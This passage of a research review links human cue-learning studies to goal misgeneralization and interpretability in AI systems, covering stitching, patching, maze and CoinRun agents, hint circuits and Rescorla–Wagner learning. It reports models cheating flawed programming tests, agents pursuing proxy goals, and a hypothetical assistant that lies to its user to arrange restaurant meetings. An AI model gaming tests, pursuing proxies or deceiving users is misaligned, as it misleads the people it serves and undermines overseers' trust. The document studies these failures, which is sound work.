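The first, model stitching, joins the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other. It needs no adapter because the versions share an architecture and descend from the same weights. On the textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus had a d′ of +0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04. A hybrid with 8 base layers below 24 fine-tuned ones scored +0.59, and one with 8 fine-tuned layers below 24 base ones scored −0.50. The early layers were therefore enough to produce the difference, which is surprising if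 one expects fine-tuning to change only the final steps towards an answer.

But both hybrids fell outside the range of their parents, so stitching had effects of its own. As a control, Laubrock stitched the same models on judging factual statements, a task that fine-tuning had hardly affected, and the hybrids stayed close to their parents. But the models were well above chance on that task. Near chance, a small disturbance can reorder the texts, so a better control would have been a task that fine-tuning had not affected and on which the models were near chance.

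The second transplant, activation patching, is more selective. The researcher runs one version of the model (the donor) on a prompt and stores its states after a chosen layer. The researcher then runs the other version on the same prompt, replacing its states at selected positions with the donor's. Halfway through Apertus, replacing the states at the text's positions changed almost nothing. Replacing those at the positions after the text moved the base model from +0.43 to −0.42 and the fine-tuned one from −0.04 to +0.41.

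By that layer, then, the difference was in how the model used the text when it reached the question. The encoding of the text also mattered. By the middle of the network, later positions have already drawn on the text's states in earlier layers, and in the lower layers of Apertus the text positions carried part of the difference.

Fine-tuning repaired a different judgment, that of whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in all six base models, yet the Apertus base model's answers had a d′ of −0.88. When Laubrock applied a probe trained on statements without "not" to the negated ones, its d′ was −1.43. The probe had apparently learned whether the city and the country belong together, which is a good indicator of truth only in statements without "not". After fine-tuning, a probe trained the same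 way had a d′ of +3.05, and the model's answers were perfect. Laubrock did not check statement by statement whether the base model's answers had followed this association.

Fine-tuning sometimes repaired what the model encoded rather than the readout. In OLMo 2, transplanting only the fine-tuned states of the statement itself, at layer 12, into the base model transferred 82% of the improvement, so the base model's upper layers could already use the new encoding.

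### A readout learned from newspapers

Laubrock also tested whether training data could determine the direction of the readout. He trained five versions of OLMo 2's base model on the same 20,000 conversations and added 1,994 judgments of German news texts for four of them. The first of these four had correct authorship labels, the second had labels that followed a stereotype, with the more formal texts labelled "AI", and the third had random labels. The fourth was trained on an unrelated question about each text's topic. The table gives the average d′ of the authorship answers over three training runs.

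| Added judgments | New news texts | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct authorship labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Stereotyped labels | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Unrelated question | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Correct labels greatly improved the answers on news and also helped on textbook summaries, a different genre written by a different AI. On the chats, the same labels made the answers worse than guessing. The models still contained the relevant information, since probes trained inside them separated the chats with a d′ of 1.32, compared with 1.42 in the base model.

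To find out what the answers were based on, Laubrock trained a probe to recognize AI-written news in the original base model, then applied it to the chats. The probe ranked them the wrong way round (d′ = −0.44). Its scores still had a rank correlation of .68 with the answers of the models given correct labels, compared with .04 for those given random labels. Word frequencies learned from the same news texts correlated less strongly with the answers (.32), and the probe's correlation was still .63 after controlling for them.

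This looks much like goal misgeneralization in a simple judgment. The labels were correct, the news features were valid in training, and the models kept using them where they were misleading. The demonstration is also better controlled than the comparison of released models, because only the added judgments differed. But it covers only one base model and a light form of fine-tuning. The version without added judgments did not reproduce the decline in OLMo 2's official fine-tuned version, so that decline may have had another cause.

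### Inside the agents that misgeneralized

Before Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined the internals of an agent trained on an earlier version of the game. It used attribution, which estimates how much each part of a hidden layer raises or lowers an output, and applied it mainly to the critic's estimate of success. One layer contained recognizable detectors for coins, enemies and buzzsaws, and seeing a coin raised the estimate.

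Hilton and colleagues checked their interpretation by editing the network's weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws. The share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% over 10,000 levels, while failures from other causes barely changed, so the buzzsaw detector clearly affected behaviour. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent, it failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edited agent must still have been detecting many buzzsaws in some other way.

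The coin detector was a poor guide to the agent's goal. When Langosco and colleagues ran the published network on levels with displaced coins, it behaved just like their own agents. During training, a visible coin meant that success was near, so the critic could use the coin even if the actor never steered towards it. In the displaced levels, attribution generally no longer gave the coin a positive value. Either the detector responded less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, which Laubrock would call a change in encoding, or later layers gave its response less weight, a change in readout.

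Features were also easier to interpret in agents whose training was more varied. Two researchers rated the features of agents trained on different numbers of levels, and on average judged about 20% interpretable after training on 100 levels and about 84% after 100,000. The ratings were noisy and not completely blind. If the pattern holds more widely, networks will be hardest to interpret when their training had little variety, which is also when a proxy is most likely to go unnoticed.

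*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines two competing goals in one of the maze agents from the original experiments. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Three distances in the maze, such as the distance from the fork between the two routes to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The agent's behaviour therefore depended more on the maze than "goes to the corner" suggests.

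About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of values laid out roughly like a map of the maze. In 11 of them, high values marked the location of the cheese. To test whether the agent used these 11 channels, the researchers replaced the values in them with values from a different maze. When the cheese was elsewhere in that maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. This second figure is the control, because it measures the effect of a swap that leaves the information about the cheese unchanged.

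Changing a single value out of 32,768 often sent the agent towards a chosen spot. But moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

Mini and colleagues then tried to weaken each goal. They ran the network on a maze with and without cheese and called the difference between its internal states the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. The researchers could suppress pursuit of the intended target but not of the proxy, which is the opposite of what a designer would want.

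### Turning down a cue in a language model

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, came closer to removing reliance on a misleading cue. They gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a wrong option. The hint could be a statement such as "I think the answer is B", a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or a worked example with the wrong label. They then looked for the attention heads (components that control which earlier tokens a position draws on) responsible when a model abandoned a correct answer.

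For each question, Gupta and colleagues reset selected heads to the output they had produced without the hint. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, resetting eight heads reversed between 69% and 92% of the answers the hint had changed, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. The four kinds of hint shared much of this mechanism. In the two models tested for this, resetting heads chosen without using one kind of hint still reversed 60% to 98% of the errors that hint caused. But the same heads had only a modest role in free-form answers.

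Resetting heads requires a copy of the question without the hint, so it isn't a practical remedy. Gupta and colleagues also tried cutting all attention to the hint by 90%. In Gemma-2-2b, this removed 75% of the errors that a wrong hint added, but also 76% of the accuracy that a correct hint added. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 85% and 60%. The edit lowered utilization whether or not the cue was right. This helps when a cue has no validity, but a user's suggestion is often informative. A better remedy would have to separate good suggestions from bad ones, which is much of the original problem.

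Their work also shows how much the choice of controls matters. The last stage of post-training, which used reinforcement learning, had generally strengthened the effect of hints. Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions before and after this stage, which moved each version's response to suggested answers 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. But in Tulu-3-8B, swapping some random sets of layers moved it 63% to 74% of the way. These sets included a layer with an important head from the same mechanism. The researchers ran new controls without this layer, and none of the 20 new sets for each model moved the response by as much as 30%. The new controls support their account, although the first results had helped decide which layers to exclude.

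Internal measurements might also give early warning that a model is learning a proxy. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming tasks whose automatic tests could be cheated. They used direct probes, activations and written reasoning to assess whether a model could predict what the tests would accept and reason about how that differed from a correct solution. This ability appeared before sustained cheating, and the direct-probe score predicted when cheating would begin and how severe it would be. This was specification gaming, because the reward itself was flawed. It is less clear whether similar measurements could predict goal misgeneralization under a correct reward.

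### Decoding is not use, and editing can mislead

Successfully reading a property from a network with a probe does not establish that the network uses that property. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists this among the common gaps between claims about networks and the evidence for them. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in the behaviour of models that identified the more reliable observer but did not follow that observer's report.

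Correlated cues make the problem worse. In the earlier example, the intended cue and the proxy had a correlation of .98. Suppose a network stores only the intended cue and discards the proxy. A probe trained to predict the proxy from the network's state would still achieve a correlation of .98 by using the intended cue, and a researcher could easily conclude that the network represents the proxy. Testing the probe on distinguishing cases would expose the error, but the supposed advantage of looking inside the network was that it might make such cases unnecessary.

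Interventions provide stronger evidence because they change something and measure the effect. But an edit can affect the output by a route that the network doesn't normally use, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned in 2023 (cited in Laubrock). For example, suppose a state has just two numbers, a and b. The number a tracks the proxy but has no effect on the output, while b determines the output but does not vary with the proxy. Changing the proxy in the input raises a by 1 but does not change the output, so the network's reliance on the proxy is zero.

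Now suppose a researcher believes that the network represents the proxy along the diagonal between a and b. The researcher takes the state from the changed input and transplants only its component along this diagonal into the original state:

(a, b) → (a + ½, b + ½)

The output changes by half a unit because the edit moved b, which changing the proxy itself never does. Transplanting the entire state would have avoided this mistake, because b is the same in both states. Random edits of the same size are a useful control for general disruption, but they might not expose this error, because the diagonal does affect the output more than most directions would in a larger state.

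Editing a model's internal states can also fail to add evidence beyond what its behaviour provides. Laubrock shifted models' states along the direction from their average for human text to their average for AI text. In six of 17 tests, this moved the answer more than the control edits did, always towards "human". Laubrock treats this result as a consistency check, not as direct evidence of a reversed readout, because the shifts were made at the position that produces the answer, where the two averages differ partly because the answers do. Across all the tests, including those on other judgments, the effect of a shift correlated at .91 with the difference already present in the answers.

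Internal measurements also depend on which cases are sampled. In the Gemma and Qwen models, a probe that detected AI authorship in newspaper segments ordered the chats in reverse, so a researcher who had studied only newspapers would have misread the same model's states on chats. Brunswik's rule about sampling the conditions of use therefore applies to probes as well as to behaviour. Researchers also need access to a network's internal states to use these methods, and companies usually keep those states private for their most capable models.

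## The view that a goal is more than a set of cue weights

A researcher could know exactly how strongly the cheese and the corner each affect a maze agent's next move in ordinary mazes without knowing what the agent would do if a wall blocked its usual way to the corner. It might push against the wall or find another way. On the view that a goal is more than a set of cue weights, this difference matters more than the weights, because only an agent that looks for another way is pursuing a goal.

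### Reacting and pursuing

An agent's actions, unlike a weather forecaster's predictions, partly determine what it observes next, so an agent can bring about conditions it has never met. Shah and colleagues showed this with an agent that earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. The agent learned continuously, with no separate test phase, and nobody else changed its environment. While it was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cleared all the trees in most of the 256 copies of its world, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers let the regrowth rate fall to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct.

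An agent can also reach the same end in several ways. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) imagined a cleaning robot that tries to get as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest dust to get is on the floor, so the robot cleans well. In use, it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. They call this instrumental alignment, because the robot cleans the floor only as a means of collecting dust. In side-effect alignment, cleaning is a by-product of the robot's goal. For example, a robot that tries to sweep a dusty floor as many times as possible would scatter the dust again so that it could keep sweeping. Both are forms of proxy alignment, in which a system pursues something that correlated with a good score in training.

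A regression of the first robot's movements on the features of its training rooms might give all the weight to dust on the floor and none to plants. A robot that merely reacts to floor dust would produce the same weights but, unlike the first robot, would leave the plant alone. The objection is strongest here, because a reaction fails when its cue misleads, whereas pursuit of a proxy can fail through a feature that had no validity and no utilization in training.

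An agent's behaviour also depends on its beliefs. Hubinger and colleagues describe a robot that aims to reduce the total amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that cleaning up dirt destroys it. The robot cleans well until it gets a better model of the world and then stops, whereas better information normally helps a judge.

### What counts as a goal

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. If training produces a network that carries out such a search, they call the network a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below") and its objective the mesa-objective.

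Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, which is the one a system's behaviour appears to optimize. Arguably everything has a behavioral objective, even a bottle cap, so knowing that a system has one isn't useful. Because a mesa-optimizer computes its behaviour from its mesa-objective, they expect it to keep pursuing that objective when conditions change. They say they don't know whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

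Their account suggests that a system may learn a proxy because it saves computation, a reason unrelated to the proxy's validity. Working out from scratch what serves a distant target takes a lot of computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to infer that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less computation. In a complicated environment, an agent with a slightly inaccurate proxy might even do better than one with the right target, because it can use the saved computation for planning.

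Langosco and colleagues do not require internal search, and they note that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization. Their definition compares two probabilities for an observed path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here R is a possible reward function, and d is a device, meaning a policy that has not been optimized towards a goal. The weight η is the prior probability of each. A common choice is to make p(τ | R) proportional to exp(R(τ)), so that paths with more reward are more likely. The same terms can be used to rank the possible goals, since the probability of R given the path τ is proportional to p(τ | R) · η(R).

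The comparison depends on the prior weight given to each explanation, as a simplified example shows. An agent on an open grid makes five moves right and five moves up, then stops. Suppose that agents with goals choose at random among the shortest paths, and that 20 squares are equally likely to be the goal. There are 252 shortest paths to the square where this agent stopped, so the goal-directed explanation gives its path a probability of 1 in 20 × 252, or 1 in 5,040. A device that picks each move at random from four directions would produce the path with a probability of 1 in 4¹⁰, or about 1 in a million. The path is therefore about 208 times as probable under the goal-directed explanation. But a device that had memorized this exact sequence would produce the path every time. If the prior gives that device more than about 1/5,040 of the weight it gives the goal-directed explanation, the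 memorizing device becomes the more probable explanation.

Starting the agent from a different square would help separate a goal from a memorized sequence, because the sequence would then end somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues' definition averages over the paths in the changed environment, so how well it separates goals from habits depends on how varied those paths are. They also concede that the division into agents and devices doesn't naturally fit systems of several agents.

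Shah and colleagues' definition is more permissive. It was inspired by the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing some task well. Several goals may fit at once, and which ones fit depends on the setting, so Shah and colleagues hold that there is no unique objective for behaviour to reveal. Their definition is stricter in one respect, because it requires that the system still be capable of the intended goal, and Langosco and colleagues' definition does not.

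Shah and colleagues' definition is easy to apply to a language model whose workings nobody understands. But in a house without plants, the robot that reacts to floor dust and the one that collects dust behave consistently with the same goals, so the definition gives no reason to expect them to differ when a plant appears. The stricter account does give a reason, if someone can find out whether the robot is searching.

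### How low is low reward?

Langosco and colleagues' 2022 definition of goal misgeneralization also requires low reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) pointed out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that this definition formalizes goal-directedness but leaves "low" undefined. Shah and colleagues don't specify a reference value either, although they show how a random policy performs in two of their examples. The best possible reward is a poor standard, because an agent can fall short of it and still do some good. The worst possible reward is what an agent would get if it were trying to do harm, which is not what most misalignment researchers worry about.

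Marklund and colleagues propose two other reference points. The baseline value is the expected reward if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the expected reward from a course of events unrelated to what people want, which they define formally as the simplest distribution of events that is independent of people's preferences. Performance V is then catastrophic to degree η if

V ≤ V_baseline − η · (V_baseline − V_orthogonal)

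In their small grid example, people have already brought the world close to the state they prefer and are still improving it. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent with an expected reward of 3.9 would in effect undo half of the benefit, so it would be catastrophic to degree .5.

By this standard, the best-known cases of goal misgeneralization are not equally bad. A CoinRun agent that misses the coin gets no reward, the same result as if no agent had played the level. The agent that followed its partner through the spheres in the wrong order did worse than no agent would have. But the standard measures only performance. An incompetent agent could fall just as far below the baseline, so showing that an agent was pursuing a goal would take further evidence.

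### What a regression leaves out

Psychologists doubted how much weights reveal about a judge long before anyone applied such doubts to neural networks. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, argued that even a model that predicts a judge perfectly does not reveal the judge's mental process. In his example, a judge's responses fit X + Y, but for positive values they fit √(X² + Y² + 2XY) equally well because the two expressions are equal, so the responses can't show which calculation the judge used. Hoffman borrowed the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, and he thought a regression model of a judge, like the formula, could be correct but incomplete.

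Hoffman's best illustration is a counselling psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight scores on a personality questionnaire. The psychologist described a complicated method, in which some scores counted mainly when they were extreme and others counted in pairs. Hoffman built a model with these features, and its predictions correlated .88 with the ratings, while those of an ordinary linear model correlated .91. This does not show that the psychologist was adding up weighted scores, because Hoffman's model was only one guess at the complicated method. But the psychologist's account may also have been inaccurate, as Hoffman suspected that people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.

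A regression can even give weight to a cue that the judge never saw. In another of Hoffman's examples, a judge's responses correlate .40 with one cue and zero with another, and the two cues correlate .71 with each other. The regression weights are .80 for the first cue and −.57 for the second. The regression could give the same −.57 for a judge who had no access to the second cue, for instance if the judge was using something the investigator hadn't listed.

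Judges may also switch between rules. Holzworth summarizes a 1966 experiment by Azuma and Cronbach, who asked people to learn a numerical scale whose values were a weighted sum of several cues. People picked out subsets of the cases and found a separate rule for each, though they may have merged the rules later. Azuma and Cronbach concluded that correlations over all the cases were at best a first approximation to what people were doing. Suppose a judge follows one cue in half of the cases and an uncorrelated cue in the other half. A single regression would give each cue a weight of .5 and put R_s at .71, although the judge always follows the rules.

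Patterns are even harder to capture with cue weights. Edgell and Castellan tested 198 undergraduates in 1973 on tasks with two cues that each took one of two values. The students could learn to use the combination of values even when neither cue was informative by itself. If a judge's answer depends only on whether the two cues match, and all four combinations are equally common, neither cue correlates with the answer, so the linear R_s is zero even if the judge is perfectly consistent.

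A low R_s is therefore an unreliable sign of lost competence, especially in an agent. An agent pursuing the right-hand corner of a maze moves right when the way is clear and left when it has to go round a wall. A regression of single moves on the corner's direction would average these moves and make skilful navigation look like noise.

### Interchangeable means

Brunswik's followers can reply that the lens model never applied only to judges who give an answer and stop. Brunswik and Tolman wrote in 1935 about animals that used some objects as signs and others as means. Vicarious functioning, Brunswik's term for using cues that can replace one another, also covers actions that can replace one another. A rat that finds one path closed can take another, if the maze has one, and still end up in the same place. Wolf was among the later writers who took up the theme, and proposed a generalized lens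 model in *Processes of constructing judgments and actions by competent individuals* (2000).

The lens model equation can accommodate this if each case is a whole episode and the response is the state the agent ends in. In mazes of different sizes, for example, the target could be how far to the right the cheese is, and the response how far to the right the agent stops. The cues would be the positions of the cheese and the corner at the start of the episode, because anything measured later might partly result from the agent's actions. The equation still holds because it is an identity for any two variables and any list of predictors. The agent's individual turns no longer matter, as long as they lead to the same place.

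Suppose that the cheese's position is unrelated to the corner's and that barriers block the usual route to the corner in half of the mazes. An agent that always reaches the corner has an R_s of 1. Another agent reaches it only when the route is open, and otherwise stops at places unrelated to either the corner or the cheese. If those places are as spread out as the corner positions, its R_s is .5. Without the barriers, both agents would have an R_s of 1. But an agent that gets lost in half of all mazes, with or without barriers, could also have an R_s of .5, so the overall figure isn't enough to tell whether the barriers made an agent fail.

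Scoring only end states ignores the means, which can matter as much as the end. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's meetings in restaurants. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call. The assistant reminds her how much she has missed the curry, then tells her falsely that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. Alice meets at a restaurant again, but only because the assistant lied to her.

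### Separating a habit from a goal

A two-by-two design could separate possibilities that a single test can't distinguish. In a hypothetical version, a mouse has learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. In the test mazes, the cheese is either in that corner or somewhere else, and the usual route is either open or blocked. Any barrier has to come before the routes to the cheese and the corner split, and both places must be reachable by a detour. Otherwise, the barrier might block a mouse heading for the corner but not one heading for the cheese.

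| Explanation | Together, open | Together, blocked | Apart, open | Apart, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the corner | reaches both | stays at the barrier | reaches the corner | stays at the barrier |
| Pursuit of the proxy | reaches both | detours and reaches both | reaches the corner | detours to the corner |
| Pursuit of the target | reaches both | detours and reaches both | reaches the cheese | detours to the cheese |
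| Lost competence | may reach both, since little has changed | wanders or gets stuck | wanders or gets stuck | wanders or gets stuck |

Moving the cheese while the route stays open, as in the original maze experiment, shows whether the mouse follows the target or the proxy, but not whether it is pursuing it or only reacting to it. The test could also make a mouse look safer than it is, since one that simply heads towards any cheese it sees would pass and then get stuck at the first barrier. Blocking the route while the cheese is in the corner shows whether the mouse can make a detour, but not whether it is trying to reach the cheese or the corner. The mazes with both changes are also needed, because a mouse might go round a barrier only when there is cheese in the corner. Neither cue alone would then be enough to sustain the pursuit.

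Langosco and colleagues tried parts of this. In their small grid world they moved the goal in some cases and the starting point in others, and in CoinRun they opened up the end wall. The agent ran through the opening, which ruled out the wall as its goal, but it could have had either a habit of pressing right or a goal of getting as far right as possible. A level where the agent has to take a few steps left before it can reach the right-hand end would distinguish the two.

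A mouse that stays at every barrier would be the hardest to interpret. It might have no goal, or it might have one but lack the skill to find a detour. Designers could make the result clearer by including detours in training while leaving the cheese in the corner, so that the mouse learns to find detours but not whether its goal should be the cheese or the corner. The test would then need new kinds of barriers, because the mouse might have learned a fixed response to the old ones. Results would also be a matter of degree, since the maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

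No set of barriers could prove that the mouse searches for routes in the sense that Hubinger and colleagues require, because a large enough collection of learned reactions could get past every barrier in the test. Shah and colleagues' definition does not depend on whether the mouse searches. The difference does matter for predicting what the mouse will do at a barrier unlike any it has met, where searching may find a way round that learned reactions alone would miss.

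## Which of two correlated cues a learner comes to rely on

A tester can examine a trained system by displacing the cheese, blocking a route or transplanting internal states, but first has to choose which cues to investigate. Predicting which cues the system will rely on would make that choice easier. Langosco and colleagues expected learned proxies to use features that are simpler than the intended objective, or that the learner's built-in tendencies favour. All ten of their CoinRun agents ran to the right, so the choice of proxy doesn't seem to be random.

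A learner might give most weight to the most valid cue, the one that best predicts the target. It might instead favor the most salient cue, the one it picks up most easily, regardless of validity. Or it might split its weight among redundant cues. Validity can't explain the CoinRun result, because the coin and the end of the level were equally valid cues in training.

### People and redundant cues

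Psychologists studied these possibilities by asking people to predict a target from several cues over many trials and telling them the correct answer after each trial. Holzworth summarizes most of the early experiments. Summers (1962) gave ninth-grade students three visual cues that differed in validity. The students responded to all three at once and relied on each in proportion to its validity throughout the session.

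Later experiments showed that people's use of one cue can also depend on the others. Dudycha and Naylor (1966) found that adding a second, uncorrelated cue always improved performance when the first cue's validity was .40 and always worsened it when that validity was .80. Busemeyer and colleagues (1993), in *Cue Competition Effects*, found that raising one cue's validity reduced the effect of another, even though the two were statistically independent. Regression weights would not change in this way, because the best weight for an uncorrelated cue is its own validity.

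Redundant cues are harder to study because raising the correlation between cues also changes either their validities or how predictable the target is. Naylor and Schenck (1968) gave 90 undergraduates 200 trials with two cues that had a correlation of 0, .4 or .8. Achievement and consistency both rose with redundancy. But to keep the target's predictability, R_e, constant, two equally valid cues with correlation ρ must each have a validity of R_e · √((1 + ρ)/2). If R_e is .9, raising ρ from 0 to .8 raises each validity from .64 to .85, so people may do better simply because each cue is more valid.

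Two experiments disagree about how people weight redundant cues. In one, Miller and Sarafino (1970) used five cues whose validities, or correlations with the target, were .6, .5, .4, .3 and .2. The cues were uncorrelated for one group, while for another the three weakest correlated .75 with one another. The second group predicted the target less accurately and gave the redundant cues too much weight, apparently because people matched their weights to each cue's validity. By my calculation from these figures, a regression would have given the three redundant cues weights of about .52, .12 and −.28.

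Brehmer (1971) tested the same idea on 40 undergraduates and did not confirm it. He moved people from one task to another, changing either the validities or the regression weights while keeping the other the same. For example, two uncorrelated cues with validities of .8 and .4 have the same regression weights as two cues with validities of .6 and 0 and a correlation of −.5. People were more consistent when the validities were higher, and Brehmer concluded that neither validities nor regression weights alone explained how people used the cues.

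Schmitt and Dudycha (1975), in *Positive and negative cue redundancy in multiple cue probability learning*, varied the redundancy of two cues while holding their validities and the task's predictability constant. In the more predictable of their two tasks, the cues had validities of .6 and .2 and a correlation of either .89 or −.63. The best regression weights were 2.03 and −1.61 with the positive correlation, and 1.20 and .96 with the negative one. After 150 trials, people's weights were closer to the validities than to these regression weights, but people hardly distinguished the stronger cue from the weaker one, which looks more like splitting weight between the cues than following validity. Achievement was about the same at both levels of redundancy, because people with positively correlated cues were more consistent but matched the environment less well.

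Eimas (1969) tested splitting more directly. He trained 270 children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade on a task with two, three or four redundant visual cues, then tested each cue alone. In nearly all conditions, children had learned something about two cues, often about three and occasionally about four. Older children learned about more cues. Children learned less about each cue when the task had more of them. Testing only one cue would therefore not have shown that a child had others to fall back on.

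### When equally valid cues compete

Edgell, Neace and colleagues, in *Salience in Learning in a Probabilistic Environment*, asked 118 students to diagnose imaginary patients with disease X or disease O. The test results were the colour, shape and size of a geometric figure. In earlier work, people had used each of these cues equally when it was the only relevant one. In this study, two cues were relevant, equally valid and independent of each other. Each moved the probability of a disease 20 percentage points up or down from 50%, so a person whose responses matched the probabilities would have a utilization of .20 for both.

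The table gives average utilization in the last 80 of 400 trials. In a second experiment, with 121 other students, the researchers swapped the disease labels, so a circle usually meant X instead of O.

| Relevant cues | Original labels | Exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | .130 and .153 | .149 and .041 |
| Shape and size | .132 and .058 | .027 and .058 |
| Colour and size | .158 and .083 | .109 and .057 |

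In the first experiment, students used size much less than the cue it competed with, although all three cues had seemed equally salient before. Swapping the labels cut the use of shape by about three-quarters, presumably because a circle looks like an O. A single salience score for each cue could not explain these results, because a cue's salience depended on what it competed with and what it had to predict.

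In a third experiment, 78 students had only one cue. Utilization was .242 for a highly salient cue and .236 for a less salient one, which suggests that salience matters mainly when cues compete. But the evidence on competition is mixed. Edgell's group had found that making an irrelevant cue more salient didn't reduce the use of a relevant one, while Kruschke and Johansen (1999) found that it did and argued that the earlier experiments had too little statistical power.

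Expectations can also make a valid cue harder to learn. Wang, Christie and colleagues (2016), in *Global Cue Inconsistency Diminishes Learning of Cue Validity*, had 107 students guess the winner of a game after looking into one of three boxes, only one of which was informative. Students chose that box more often as its validity rose from 75% to 100%. But they used the highly valid box less successfully when the player with fewer tokens in it usually won, even though the box was just as informative.

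### How a shared error divides the weight

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how animals learn to expect an outcome from the cues that precede it:

ΔV_i = α_i · β · (λ − ΣV)

V_i is the strength of the association between cue i and the outcome, and ΔV_i is its change on one trial. α_i is the cue's salience, β depends on the outcome, λ is the strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present. λ − ΣV is the prediction error. Because the cues share this error, an animal stops learning about any of them once they together predict the outcome.

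Suppose that two cues always occur together and start with no strength. On every trial they have the same β and error, so their strengths grow in the ratio of their saliences until they add up to λ. If λ is 1 and the saliences are .1 and .3, the strengths end at .25 and .75. With β at 1, the first trial adds .1 and .3, which leaves an error of .6, so the second adds .06 and .18. Either cue on its own would eventually reach 1, which fits Edgell and colleagues' result with single cues. Psychologists call it overshadowing when a cue gains less strength because it occurs with another cue.

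The order of training also affects which cue a learner relies on. If one cue already predicts the outcome when a second cue is added, there is no prediction error left, so the animal learns nothing about the second cue. Psychologists call this blocking. A learner could therefore rely on a less salient cue because it encountered that cue first.

The rule is mathematically the same as one that engineers had used since 1960 to train simple linear networks, as Qiao (2025) recounts in *Attention as Conditioning*. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, changes each weight in proportion to the error times the weight's input. Suppose a one-layer linear network has to predict z and receives it twice, once as z and once as 2z. Its output is w₁z + w₂(2z), and both weights start at zero. The second weight grows twice as fast because its input is twice as large, and it also multiplies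 that larger input, so the second input contributes four times as much to the output. The weights end at .2 and .4, and the second input supplies 80% of the prediction. In general, scaling one copy by c gives it a share of c²/(1 + c²).

These divisions are permanent only if the cues are perfectly redundant. If the cues sometimes differ, the errors in those cases gradually move the weights towards the regression solution. In the earlier two-cue example, the intended cue had a validity of .90, the proxy had a validity of .88, and their correlation was .98. Suppose a learner follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a β of 1, and the intended cue has a salience of .1 and the proxy .3. The table gives the average weights after different amounts of training, and the achievement they would produce.

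| Trials | Weight on intended cue | Weight on proxy | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | .24 | .64 | .889 |
| 124 | .45 | .45 | .894 |
| 1,500 | .94 | −.04 | .900 |

Within ten trials, the learner is close to its best possible achievement and divides its weight between the cues roughly by salience. The weights take more than a hundred further trials to become even, and well over a thousand before validity determines them. All three answers can therefore describe the same learner at different times. Because of the flat maximum, the score hardly improves during the later stages, so designers who stop training when the score levels off may stop while salience still determines the weights.

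The rule doesn't explain everything people do. The cues in Edgell and colleagues' study varied independently, so the rule predicts that students would end up using them equally, but differences in how much they used each cue remained after 400 trials. The rule also fails to predict the lasting competition between independent cues that Busemeyer and colleagues found.

### Simplicity and salience in neural networks

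Machine learning researchers first approached the question through simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions rather than complex ones. In 2021 Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues described a related effect, gradient starvation, in which a network learns some predictive features and leaves others unused. This happens for a reason similar to blocking: once a network can classify its training cases from one feature, little error remains to drive learning about the rest.

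Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained image classifiers on pictures in which several cues each determined the correct label. In one set, the cues were an object's colour, shape, size and orientation. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures in which the cues disagreed. Three kinds of network all classified mainly by colour. When the researchers left colour out, the networks mostly used size. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The order was largely the same across ten random starting points.

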